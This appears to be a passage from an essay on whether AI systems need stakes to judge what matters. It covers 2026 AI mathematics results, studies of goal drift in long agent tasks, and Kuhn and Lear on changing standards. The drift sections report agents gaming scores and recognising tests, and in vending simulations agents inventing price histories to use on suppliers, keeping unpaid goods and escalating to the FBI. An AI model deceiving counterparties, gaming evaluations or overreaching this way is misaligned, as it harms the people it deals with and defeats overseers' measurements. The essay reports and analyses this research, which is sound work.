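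Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Researchers in the field had chosen this problem almost half a century earlier. Two companies reached the result at nearly the same time, which suggests that they were working from the same list of famous problems.

Google DeepMind's result of 2 December involved an expert more openly. Among the ordinary whole numbers, 6 breaks into primes only as 2 × 3, but among numbers of the form a + b√−5 it is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible group should occur. Groups with more symmetries should be rarer. Two such groups have nine elements, one with 6 symmetries and the other with 48, so the first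 should occur eight times as often.

According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026), a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

In July Alpöge had used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. For example, the formula that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) has an inverse, which turns (x, y) into (x − y², y). The conjecture was that every formula that passes a certain simple test has an inverse of this kind. Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with suggesting the problem. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that anyone can check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about it.

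| Result | Who chose the problem | Who chose the approach | Who found the decisive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Largely Claude, by Alpöge's account |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI, from the Millennium list | Disputed | OpenAI's agents |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | People and models | People and models |
| VP ≠ VNP | The companies, from a famous open problem | Unclear | The companies' models |
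| Cohen–Lenstra, one case | People, from a conjecture of the 1980s | Pagano and the agents | The agents, with Pagano's guidance |
| Jacobian conjecture | Mathew, who suggested it to Alpöge | Unclear | Alpöge and Claude |

The first column contains only people and companies. The models did most in the last one.

### Why a proof checker is not enough

The agents needed a sense of relevance for these successes even though they could keep trying until the checker accepted something. A checker rejects false steps but accepts any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, whether or not it helps prove the theorem. In Go, the result of every game shows whether a program's choices worked, but nobody had ever completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

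Blind trial and error would also have been hopeless. If a proof depends on 20 choices in a row, with ten plausible options each time, there are 10²⁰ possible routes. Even 10,000 agents, each trying one route per second for 88 hours, would cover only about 3.2 billion of them, or one in 30 billion. The agents must have ignored nearly everything they could have tried, and most of what they ignored must have been options that wouldn't have helped.

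They had learned to do this partly from human proofs and partly from training in which an automatic check decided the reward, so their sense of what matters in a proof is only partly borrowed. Although it came from problems with known answers, it also worked on problems whose answers were not known. This goes beyond precedent and is hard to reconcile with the broad claim that a system with nothing at stake can only find relevant what people have already found relevant.

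It's fair to describe the models in the early stages of the Riemann proof as excellent assistants to people who cared about the problem. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and had tried to learn every tool that might bear on it. He set the direction, and Pagano guided the agents at DeepMind. Someone who thinks stakes are necessary can point to their involvement. But the description fits the end of the proof badly, because by then Alpöge was falling behind the models.

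The successes are also a selected sample. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mentions that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, but a list of solved problems leaves out the ones on which agents made no progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this concern does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the problem to watch. That rules out the suspicion that AI solves only obscure problems that happen to be easy, but it does not show how often models fail to find what is relevant to a problem.

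### New ideas or new connections

Williams notes that in March Tao had said a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas nobody had linked. A new connection would fit the view that recombining familiar parts is enough, while a new type of mathematics would be more like the electron, a concept that people once lacked.

Alpöge seems to describe mostly a connection between existing tools, namely Stepanov's method, Fourier analysis and theta lifts. But he also calls one of the two combined ideas "new and shocking", and a chain of lifts that gets longer as X grows may deserve a theory of its own. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to the "new ideas in this proof" and look forward to explanations of them. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

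Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which is still far more than a person can take in quickly. In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Nobody can sort the proof's ideas into old and new until people understand them better, so the proof is not yet evidence for recombination over the discovery of new concepts.

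The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people an understanding they can share, and that these AI proofs do not. If they are right, "proof" is the wrong word for what Claude produced. But the hypothesis is still true, and Claude had to work out which of the many facts of number theory would establish it.

### Questions that no person had asked

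Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the limit of the evidence, because people had already chosen the goal in both cases. AlphaGo found a surprising way to win at Go, and Claude found surprising steps towards a theorem that people had wanted for 167 years.

The Riemann hypothesis began when Riemann, who was trying to count primes, noticed where the zeros seemed to lie. He wrote that he had put aside the search for a proof after a few brief attempts, because he did not need it for his immediate purpose. Cohen and Lenstra started from tables of class groups in which some groups were oddly rare. In both cases somebody picked out a pattern that no one had asked about, and the resulting question shaped other people's work for decades. An AI system that did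 the same would have found something relevant without an existing problem to judge it against.

The most promising candidate from 2026 is a by-product of a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic reported that an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it, and that Claude had instead improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told TechSpot that AI could evidently do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

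Claude switched from the problem it had been given to one where it could make progress, which is part of what Hamming meant by choosing problems well. But number theorists had been trying to raise that percentage for decades, so Claude was choosing among questions that people had already marked as worthwhile.

Older programs have generated questions that people found worth answering. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti looked for patterns in networks of points joined by lines. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. Fan Chung proved this in 1988, and other mathematicians worked on further conjectures from the program. However, Graffiti did not reshape its field, and Fajtlowicz had chosen which quantities it compared.

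A discovery from 2022 comes closer to reshaping one. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had trained programs to sort elliptic curves, a much-studied family of equations, by a property called rank. The programs did this surprisingly well from a list of simple counts, one for each prime. To find out why, Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, averaged the counts over many curves of the same rank. The averages rose and fell in waves that no one had predicted. These waves are now called "murmurations" and became a research topic. The programs were using something in the data, but it took people to wonder why they succeeded and to plot the averages.

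Choosing a problem also means judging when it can be solved, and neither people nor models did this well in 2026. After the August result, the number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from its methods to the full hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution. Both may have been right about those methods, since the proof three months later took a different route. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%, according to Mowshowitz. It later recognised that its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question itself as a sign that someone might already have a proof.

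Famous problems hide this weakness, because a company can afford to work on them before anyone knows whether they are ready to be solved. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that on 7 December Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and many other famous statements in number theory. People had already judged each of those questions worth writing down. To find a question of its own, a model would need to go through the tables of curves or class groups without a theorem to prove, and pick out the waves or the missing groups as something to explain.

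## Why agents lose their priorities in long autonomous tasks

A model that spent weeks going through tables of elliptic curves would have to remember what it was looking for the whole time. AI agents, which are language models that use tools over a long series of steps, often drift gradually from their assigned goal. Researchers call this goal drift.

One explanation is that the goal never mattered to the agent, so nothing brings it back when it strays. A shopkeeper with rent to pay, by contrast, doesn't need to be reminded to make money. The other explanation is that agents are not yet good enough at keeping track of a long task.

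If agents drift from their priorities because they lack capability, drift should shrink as models, memory and supervision improve. None of these improvements gives an agent anything to lose, so some drift should remain if the cause is a lack of stakes. But while models can still improve, any remaining drift could have either cause. Evidence for missing stakes would have to be more specific, such as a kind of drift that doesn't shrink as models improve, or one that agents show but equally capable people with much to lose avoid.

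### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. At each simulated three-month step, the agent received new prices and bought or sold shares. Some shares suited its goal and others suited the rival goal of making a profit, so its purchases showed which goal it was following.

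In one version, the agent also received news of competitors' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders, though none contained a direct instruction to change its goal. The researchers measured drift against a run without this pressure, so an agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it had a drift of 0.2. After 30 steps, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell significantly when the researchers added to the agent's instructions that its assigned goal was its only goal.

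Stronger instructions were not enough when the agent had to change its behaviour. In another version, it first had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to reducing emissions. The longer it had spent making money, the more it drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, and even after 64 steps it only sometimes kept a few shares it should have sold. Neither model had anything at stake, so stakes cannot explain the difference between them.

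### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, all the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations. The instructions were more explicit than in the original experiment, but GPT-4o mini still drifted when given them, so much of the improvement must come from better models.

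The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the newer model manage the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept drifting. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they act usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

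An agent that can state its goal but doesn't pursue it behaves as if the goal didn't matter to it, much like the patients who knew which decks were bad and kept drawing from them. But GPT-5.1 had nothing to lose and still recovered, so a model doesn't need stakes to acquire whatever the other models lacked.

In a harder test, GPT-4o mini's record included a 32-step first phase and a change of goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they already held. Unclear instructions may explain some failures of this kind. In the earlier handover test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when told that the whole budget, including existing shares, had to serve the goal.

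People with their own money at stake also hold on to shares they should sell. In 1998 the economist Terrance Odean reported on 10,000 accounts at an American stockbroker. Investors sold about 15% of the shares they could have sold at a gain, but only about 10% of those they could have sold at a loss. The losing shares they kept then did worse, on average, than the winning shares they had sold.

### Earlier text as a pattern to continue

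Language models are trained to continue text, and an agent's own past actions are part of the text it continues. Arike and colleagues tested whether this explains drift. They first replaced the money-making phase with a single message of the same length that repeated a meaningless string. Most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause.

The researchers then restored the messages the agent had received during that phase, but replaced its replies with random strings. The more of these replies an agent had in its record, the worse it did afterwards, and the decline was generally largest in the models that had drifted most in the original test. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers treat them as suggestive. The handovers in Menon and colleagues' study support the same explanation, although all of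 them started from the work of one weak model.

Menon and colleagues also tested models on records of their own earlier actions. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its opening instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. An agent therefore borrows some of its sense of what matters from its own earlier output. Reasoning seems to help it notice when that output conflicts with its instructions, though it did not help in every test.

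### Lost notes and forgotten plans

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task its software must drop or summarise older material. This can hurt performance. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, models scored much higher when they could keep their earlier reasoning.

Deciding what to keep is a judgment of relevance. Suppose an agent runs the alloy laboratory for a year and shortens its notes every week. In March it writes "one sample heavier than expected, balance recalibrated" and leaves out that the tank stood by the window. When another heavy sample turns up in June, the agent can no longer connect the two samples to the window. Nobody could have known in March that the window mattered, not even an agent whose own existence depended on the alloys. Keeping the full records and rereading them in June would have helped.

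Arjmandi distinguishes two failures that can both look like drift. In "binding drift", an agent still has its goal but applies it to the wrong thing, such as clicking on one door when it means to open another. In "commitment drift", the goal is no longer in what the agent is working with. To counter commitment drift, Arjmandi's system kept a plan in ordinary code, outside the language model. Agents in an ARC-AGI-3 game abandoned the plan 0% of the time when it was kept this way and 100% of the time when it was not, while binding errors stayed at zero.

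This is less surprising than it sounds, because in the runs without the stored plan, the program still worked out the plan but never showed it to the agent. The 100% figure also comes from just two runs of one game. The distinction is still useful, because a to-do list helps an agent that has forgotten its goal but not one that clicks on the wrong door.

### When a step becomes the goal

On a long task, an agent works on one subgoal after another. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes drift as a subgoal taking over. In one of its examples, an agent had to identify an actress before it could answer a question about her. It found her name in its first search, then made three more searches about the same film. In another, an agent checking answers kept rejecting ones that were good enough because it would accept only answers that were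 beyond doubt.

The sociologist Robert Merton described something similar in 1940 and called it the displacement of goals. Officials come to treat a rule as an end in itself, even when following it defeats the rule's purpose. Merton thought this was partly because their promotions and pensions depended on following the rules. If he was right, having something to lose can cause this kind of drift. Agents can also fixate on the measure of their success. In August 2026, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that agents in one evaluation had come to pursue their score.

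Shen and colleagues tried to correct drift with a second model that watched the agent work and sometimes intervened. Without special training, this supervisor raised scores on seven question-answering tests by an average of 1.84 points. After training that rewarded interventions that improved the final answer, it raised scores by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task. When it intervened as often as possible, the gain was 17.11 points. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor made the results worse, while a trained one improved them by 5.34 points.

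The supervisor had no more at stake than the agents it supervised, so these gains are good evidence that supervision can reduce drift without stakes. However, the supervisor learned from questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Teaching a supervisor when to step in would be much harder on a task whose outcome takes years to judge.

### A year in charge of a vending machine

Many agents fail because they don't check whether their work is going as they think it is. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs showed this in 2025 with Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that a delivery had arrived, found that it could not restock the machine, decided to close the business and eventually tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. Checking what was in storage would have prevented this. systems-analysis.ru's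 *Vending-Bench and Project Vend* calls such runs "catastrophic cycles", though it notes that the same model made more than the human baseline on average. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when a model's memory filled up.

An outside observer might be able to catch such failures early. *Goal-Drift Probes* trained simple detectors on the internal activity of a small model doing household tasks in a text-based world. Given a failing run and a successful one, a detector could identify the failing run about 99% of the time, three steps before it went wrong. The network's activity therefore contained signs of trouble that the agent did not act on.

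In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with refund demands. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The scores below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The last column compares them with the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

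| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. They seem to have largely overcome the breakdowns of 2025, but they are still far from the human figure of $63,000. The record balance has risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five more years to reach that figure. Much of the gap may come from weak bargaining and planning, which can cost an agent money even if it stays focused on its goal.

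Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but made less. Honesty can reduce earnings in this test. In the September runs, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use on suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. An agent may therefore earn less because it has kept a priority that its instructions left out, so the final balance is an imperfect measure of drift.

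Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest models available, yet it came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), which recounts a post by Andon Labs. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

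Here an agent had too much precedent, since what it had read about the test distracted it from the business. Its customers were not real, and a person who knew she was in a simulation might also focus on the examiner instead of the market. Someone who thinks stakes matter could point out that a shopkeeper with her savings in the machine would never spend a year wondering whether her customers were real. But she would have real customers, so the comparison doesn't show that stakes made the difference.

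*MerchantBench* compares AI agents with people at running an online shop. Over 48 simulated years, the best combination of model and software finished with 27.3% of the average net assets of human participants. Some agents gradually stopped acting or monitored less and less. Others failed to respond when the consequences of a decision arrived late, or wrote a false assumption into their notes and kept relying on it. Although the shop was simulated for the people too, they may have done better because they brought habits from lives in which money matters. General skill could also explain the gap.

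Andon Labs has since made the task more open with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up their own businesses and run them in the real world. Fifteen of these businesses, including one that sells funeral programmes, had made a total of 12 sales, and all fifteen were losing money. That is too few sales to judge the agents by, but the test will become informative if it runs long enough, because nobody tells the agents which product or customer matters.

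### Errors that point in no direction

An agent that had quietly replaced its goal with another one should make similar mistakes every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in this way. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is bias² plus variance. If an archer's arrows always land 3 cm to the right of the target, bias² is 9, variance is 0 and incoherence is 0. If half land 3 cm to the right and half 3 cm to the left, bias² is 0, variance is 9 and incoherence is 1.

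The researchers found that errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted, in science questions, software repairs and tests of safety-related behaviour. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, since longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were, if anything, less coherent.

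That last result leaves open whether better models can remove this weakness, because incoherence is variance's share of the total error, which can rise while the error itself falls. If bias² drops from 8 to 0.5 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 67% while total error falls from 10 to 1.5. In the study, the larger models did make fewer mistakes. The frontier models tested also date from 2025, and most of the tasks were much shorter than running a shop for a year.

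Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. Suppose each step pushes an agent one unit left or right at random. After 100 steps it will typically be about 10 units off course, and after 10,000 steps about 100. If the agent also corrects a tenth of its deviation at every step, it will typically stay within about 2.3 units, however long it works.

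Hunger corrects an animal in roughly this way, since it returns whenever the animal has gone too long without food. A weekly stock count can do the same for an agent that has nothing to lose. The experiments that gave artificial systems something to lose found no clear benefit beyond the feedback that came with it. Hägele and colleagues also reduced variance by averaging several attempts at a question, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as placing an order.

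### People who lose track with everything at stake

The psychologist John Duncan and colleagues described "goal neglect" in people in 1996. Volunteers watched pairs of letters and numbers on a screen and read out the letters on one side. Towards the end of each round, a plus sign meant they should read from the right and a minus sign meant the left. Some ignored the sign, although they could state the rule when asked. This was common among people with low scores on a reasoning test and among patients with frontal lobe damage. In later experiments, people neglected a rule more often when the instructions had included more rules, even if the extra ones did not apply at the time.

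These findings suggest that goal neglect depends on how much a person can keep in mind. But the volunteers had little at stake, and they might have remembered the sign if it had mattered to them.

The crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 lost track of their altitude even though their own lives were at stake. On 29 December 1972, as they approached Miami, the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on because its bulb had burnt out. They set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet and tried to fix the light. The autopilot stopped holding that height, probably because someone had bumped the controls, and nobody noticed until just before the aircraft hit the Everglades. About 100 people died, including the captain and the first officer.

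A subgoal took over here, as in the search for the actress, and the crew's fear of dying did not prevent it. Airlines now train crews to have one pilot watch the aircraft's path while another deals with a fault, which is a form of supervision. One accident cannot show how often stakes keep people focused on their main goal, and most crews with a faulty light land safely. The best evidence that stakes help would be that people recover from lapses when agents with the same skill and checks don't. No experiment has compared them in this way.

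### Eleven days on Fermat and 24 on the classification

Some agents have completed very long tasks without losing track of their priorities. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete version of the proof that a computer can check. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher's direction, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

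Axiom Math followed in October with the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff took 24 days to translate it into a form a computer can check. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

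Neither project evidently needed an agent with stakes of its own. But an 11-day project does not require any single agent to stay on course for 11 days, because dozens of agents can divide the work into shorter tasks. Both projects also had safeguards that a vending machine business lacks. The agents could see from the published proof what to establish next, and the proof checker rejected false steps before other agents could build on them. A shop has no such check on a bad order, and the consequences may take weeks to appear.

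The people in charge were also a safeguard, and they cared how the projects turned out. Someone who thinks agents need a stake in the outcome could say that the agents borrowed their priorities from these people day by day. Testing this would require knowing how often the researchers had to bring agents back to the task and whether later models needed fewer corrections. If the corrections fell towards zero, it would be hard to argue that the projects depended on human concern. OpenAI's agents solved a Navier–Stokes problem without a finished proof to follow, which suggests that a detailed guide is not always necessary, but they did have an exact goal and a proof checker.

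### When drift is a reasonable response

Menon and colleagues also had agents manage the queue in a simulated emergency room. The agents were instructed to see insured patients before uninsured ones, and were pressured to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions under this pressure and recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. But to get a perfect score, an agent had to leave a critical uninsured patient waiting behind an insured patient with a minor complaint. A critical patient had a 20% chance of dying at every step, and so about a one-in-three chance of surviving a five-step wait.

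A nurse who cared about her patients would rightly do badly on this test. Some of the drift in the original trading experiment may also have been more than a lapse. Arike and colleagues found that messages were most effective when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which the models had learned to value in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* criticises earlier research for relying on artificial settings and instead measures how coding agents break explicit rules with and without pressure towards competing values.

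A drift score doesn't show whether an agent has lost track of its goal or found a good reason to depart from it. The newer models' low scores are strong evidence that capability helps agents keep the priorities people give them, but the priorities given in the emergency room were the wrong ones.

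## When the standard of importance itself has to change

A hospital that has been seeing insured patients first can go back to treating the sickest first, because medicine already has that standard. Sometimes no better standard is available, and someone has to work out what should matter. The programs that play Go, write proofs or run vending machines never had to do this, so the best evidence about how it happens comes from people.

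### What chemists stopped asking

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that a major new theory changes which questions a field thinks worth answering. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals contain phlogiston, a substance that escapes when they burn or rust. This shared ingredient would explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory did not explain the resemblance, and chemists largely stopped asking about it until the twentieth century.

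Lavoisier's theory explained why metals get heavier when roasted in air. Chemists had long known that some metals do this, but hadn't thought it very important. According to Kuhn, it began to trouble them as they used balances more and came to treat weight as the measure of how much matter a thing contains.

Kuhn thought scientists had reasons for changing their standards. His later essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five criteria that they share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). But scientists can disagree about what a criterion requires. Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's in the number of circles it needed to explain roughly why planets seem to reverse direction, but not in the work of calculating where a planet will be. The criteria can also conflict, as they did in the choice between the phlogiston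 and oxygen theories.

Suppose three criteria rank three theories like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Two of the three criteria favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so counting criteria produces no winner. The philosopher Samir Okasha used a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that no rule for combining such rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single criterion always decides the result. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* replies that the problem disappears if we take seriously Kuhn's claim that scientists' own judgment also plays a part.

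The need to survive can't settle such choices, because Lavoisier's life did not depend on whether he preferred oxygen to phlogiston. Haugeland's idea of caring whether one's results make sense fits the history better. But chemists on both sides cared about that and still disagreed about what a theory of metals had to explain.

Kuhn's account gives more support to the idea that a sense of relevance can be borrowed. The five criteria outlast particular theories, so much of what looks like a new standard is the old criteria weighted differently. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* describes rational choice, in Kuhn's sense, as choice by the values of a particular activity, and examines how scientific training affects the way individuals apply those values. A model could presumably learn much of this from scientists' arguments with one another, but it would also acquire their attachment to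 the current weighting, as apprentices do.

Some critics doubt that these are changes of value at all. They accuse Kuhn of leaving theory choice without a basis in fact, and a seminar page in the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011) calls his essay deeply flawed. If evidence does settle such choices, science contains fewer novel standards than Kuhn suggests, and a system that weighed evidence well enough could make most of those choices.

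### After the buffalo

Jonathan Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, examined a much harsher case in *Radical Hope* (2006). The Crow people of the northern Great Plains had lived by hunting buffalo and defending their land against rivals such as the Sioux. A warrior earned honour by "counting coups", for example striking an armed enemy with a stick before harming him. By the mid-1880s the buffalo were almost gone, the US government had stopped war between tribes, and the Crow had moved to a reservation.

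The Crow chief Plenty Coups told his biographer, Frank Linderman, that after the buffalo went away "nothing happened", though he himself had taken up farming and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear suggests he meant that nothing could count any longer as the kind of event that Crow life had consisted of. Cooking a meal had once helped people get ready to hunt or fight, and now it only kept them alive. However brave a man was, nothing he did on the reservation would have qualified as counting coups.

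The Crow case is difficult for anyone who thinks things matter to us because our lives are precarious. Hunger and disease were killing people on the reservation, so the Crow had at least as much to lose as before. They could still tell what would keep them alive, but they had lost the standard by which one way of staying alive was better than another, and the danger did not give them a new one.

When Plenty Coups was about nine, he had dreamed that the buffalo vanished and a storm flattened a forest, leaving only the tree where a chickadee lived. The Crow thought the chickadee listened and learned from others' successes and failures, and the elders took the dream to mean that the tribe should do the same. The dream gave them a way to proceed, but it did not show what a good Crow life without buffalo would be like. Lear calls the resulting attitude radical hope, which is hope for something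 good that one does not yet have the concepts to understand.

Someone who thinks stakes are essential has a good answer. Plenty Coups looked for a new standard because he and his people had to go on living. If nobody played chess any more, a chess program would just stop, with no reason to look for something else to do. Having to go on living also tests the new standard, since people eventually find out whether they can bear to live by it.

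On this account, having something at stake prompts the search for a new standard and exposes some bad results, but it doesn't explain how to choose between candidates. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, had as much at stake as Plenty Coups, yet Lear argues that he went wrong by putting his hope in the Ghost Dance, a religious movement that promised the return of the buffalo. A people can also survive for generations under a standard that makes them miserable. And if a helpline's managers have dropped call length as their measure, they could prompt the search themselves by asking a model to propose another.

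Lear bases his reading on a few words that a biographer wrote down, and presents it as what Plenty Coups might have meant. But the distinction between surviving and having something to live for doesn't depend on that reading.

### Choosing values one does not yet have

Individuals face a smaller version of the problem. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has done it says that life is now wonderful and that no human could understand why. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. People can't know what parenthood is like until they become parents, and becoming a parent can change what they care about.

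Suppose a woman would now rate a quiet life without children at 8 and parenthood at 3. If she had a child, she would come to rate them at 2 and 9. She should stay childless by her present values but have the child by her later ones. Whichever she does, she will probably end up thinking she chose well. Even if she knew all four numbers, she couldn't work out from them which pair to use. Paul suggests that she decide whether she wants to discover what her life and preferences would become, instead of trying to work out which life would be better.

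A language model trained on what thousands of parents wrote might predict the woman's later ratings better than she could, which is an advantage of borrowing from the human record. But a better prediction would not settle whether the choice should be based on her present values or her later ones.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that such changes often happen gradually, as people work their way into a value over years, rather than in a single leap. In one of her examples, a student takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music, though she doesn't yet hear much in it. She might promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. She knows that chocolate is a poor reason to listen, and she would think the class had failed if she finished it still caring only about the chocolate. Callard calls reasons like hers "proleptic", meaning that they stand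 in for a value the person so far grasps only in part.

A designer might try to build what Callard describes, a system that treats its present measure of success as provisional and expects to find fault with it. The artificial curiosity systems did not do this, because a designer had fixed their top-level measure. But Callard's music student has a teacher who already loves the music, and Paul's expectant mother can talk to parents, so each can learn from people who already hold the value she is acquiring. Lear's case is harder in this respect, because no Crow elder had ever lived well without the buffalo.

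### Whether changing a standard has precedents too

People have also written about how they changed their standards, in the books by Kuhn and Lear, court judgments, religious disputes and the minutes of committees that decided to count something else. A model trained on such texts has learned from examples of people who asked what an old rule was for, borrowed a standard from a neighbouring field, or tried a new one for a year before committing to it. So even when no precedent shows which standard is right, there may be many that show how to look for one.

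*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers a reason to think this could work. It argues that people hold many of their values because these serve more basic ones, so an observer who works out the hierarchy can predict what people would value in outcomes nobody has encountered. The alloy laboratory values metals that don't corrode because they make lasting hulls, and people want lasting hulls because they want safe and affordable ships. They want clean water to stay healthy. If safety, affordability and health all matter because they help people live well, the laboratory can at least begin to compare a shorter-lived hull with a cleaner harbour.

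The method works only while the more basic value still makes sense and people roughly agree on how much each thing contributes to it. For a Crow warrior, bravery in battle was not merely a means to something he could also have pursued on a farm. Lear thinks the Crow had to change their idea of courage itself. Courage had meant planting a stick in the ground during a battle and refusing to retreat from it, and it came to include facing an unknown future without giving up or pretending that the past would return.

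In his interview with AXRP, Armstrong calls this kind of move "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept into a new framework after the old one has broken down. He says physicists did this when they gave up the ether and carried old results over into the new physics.

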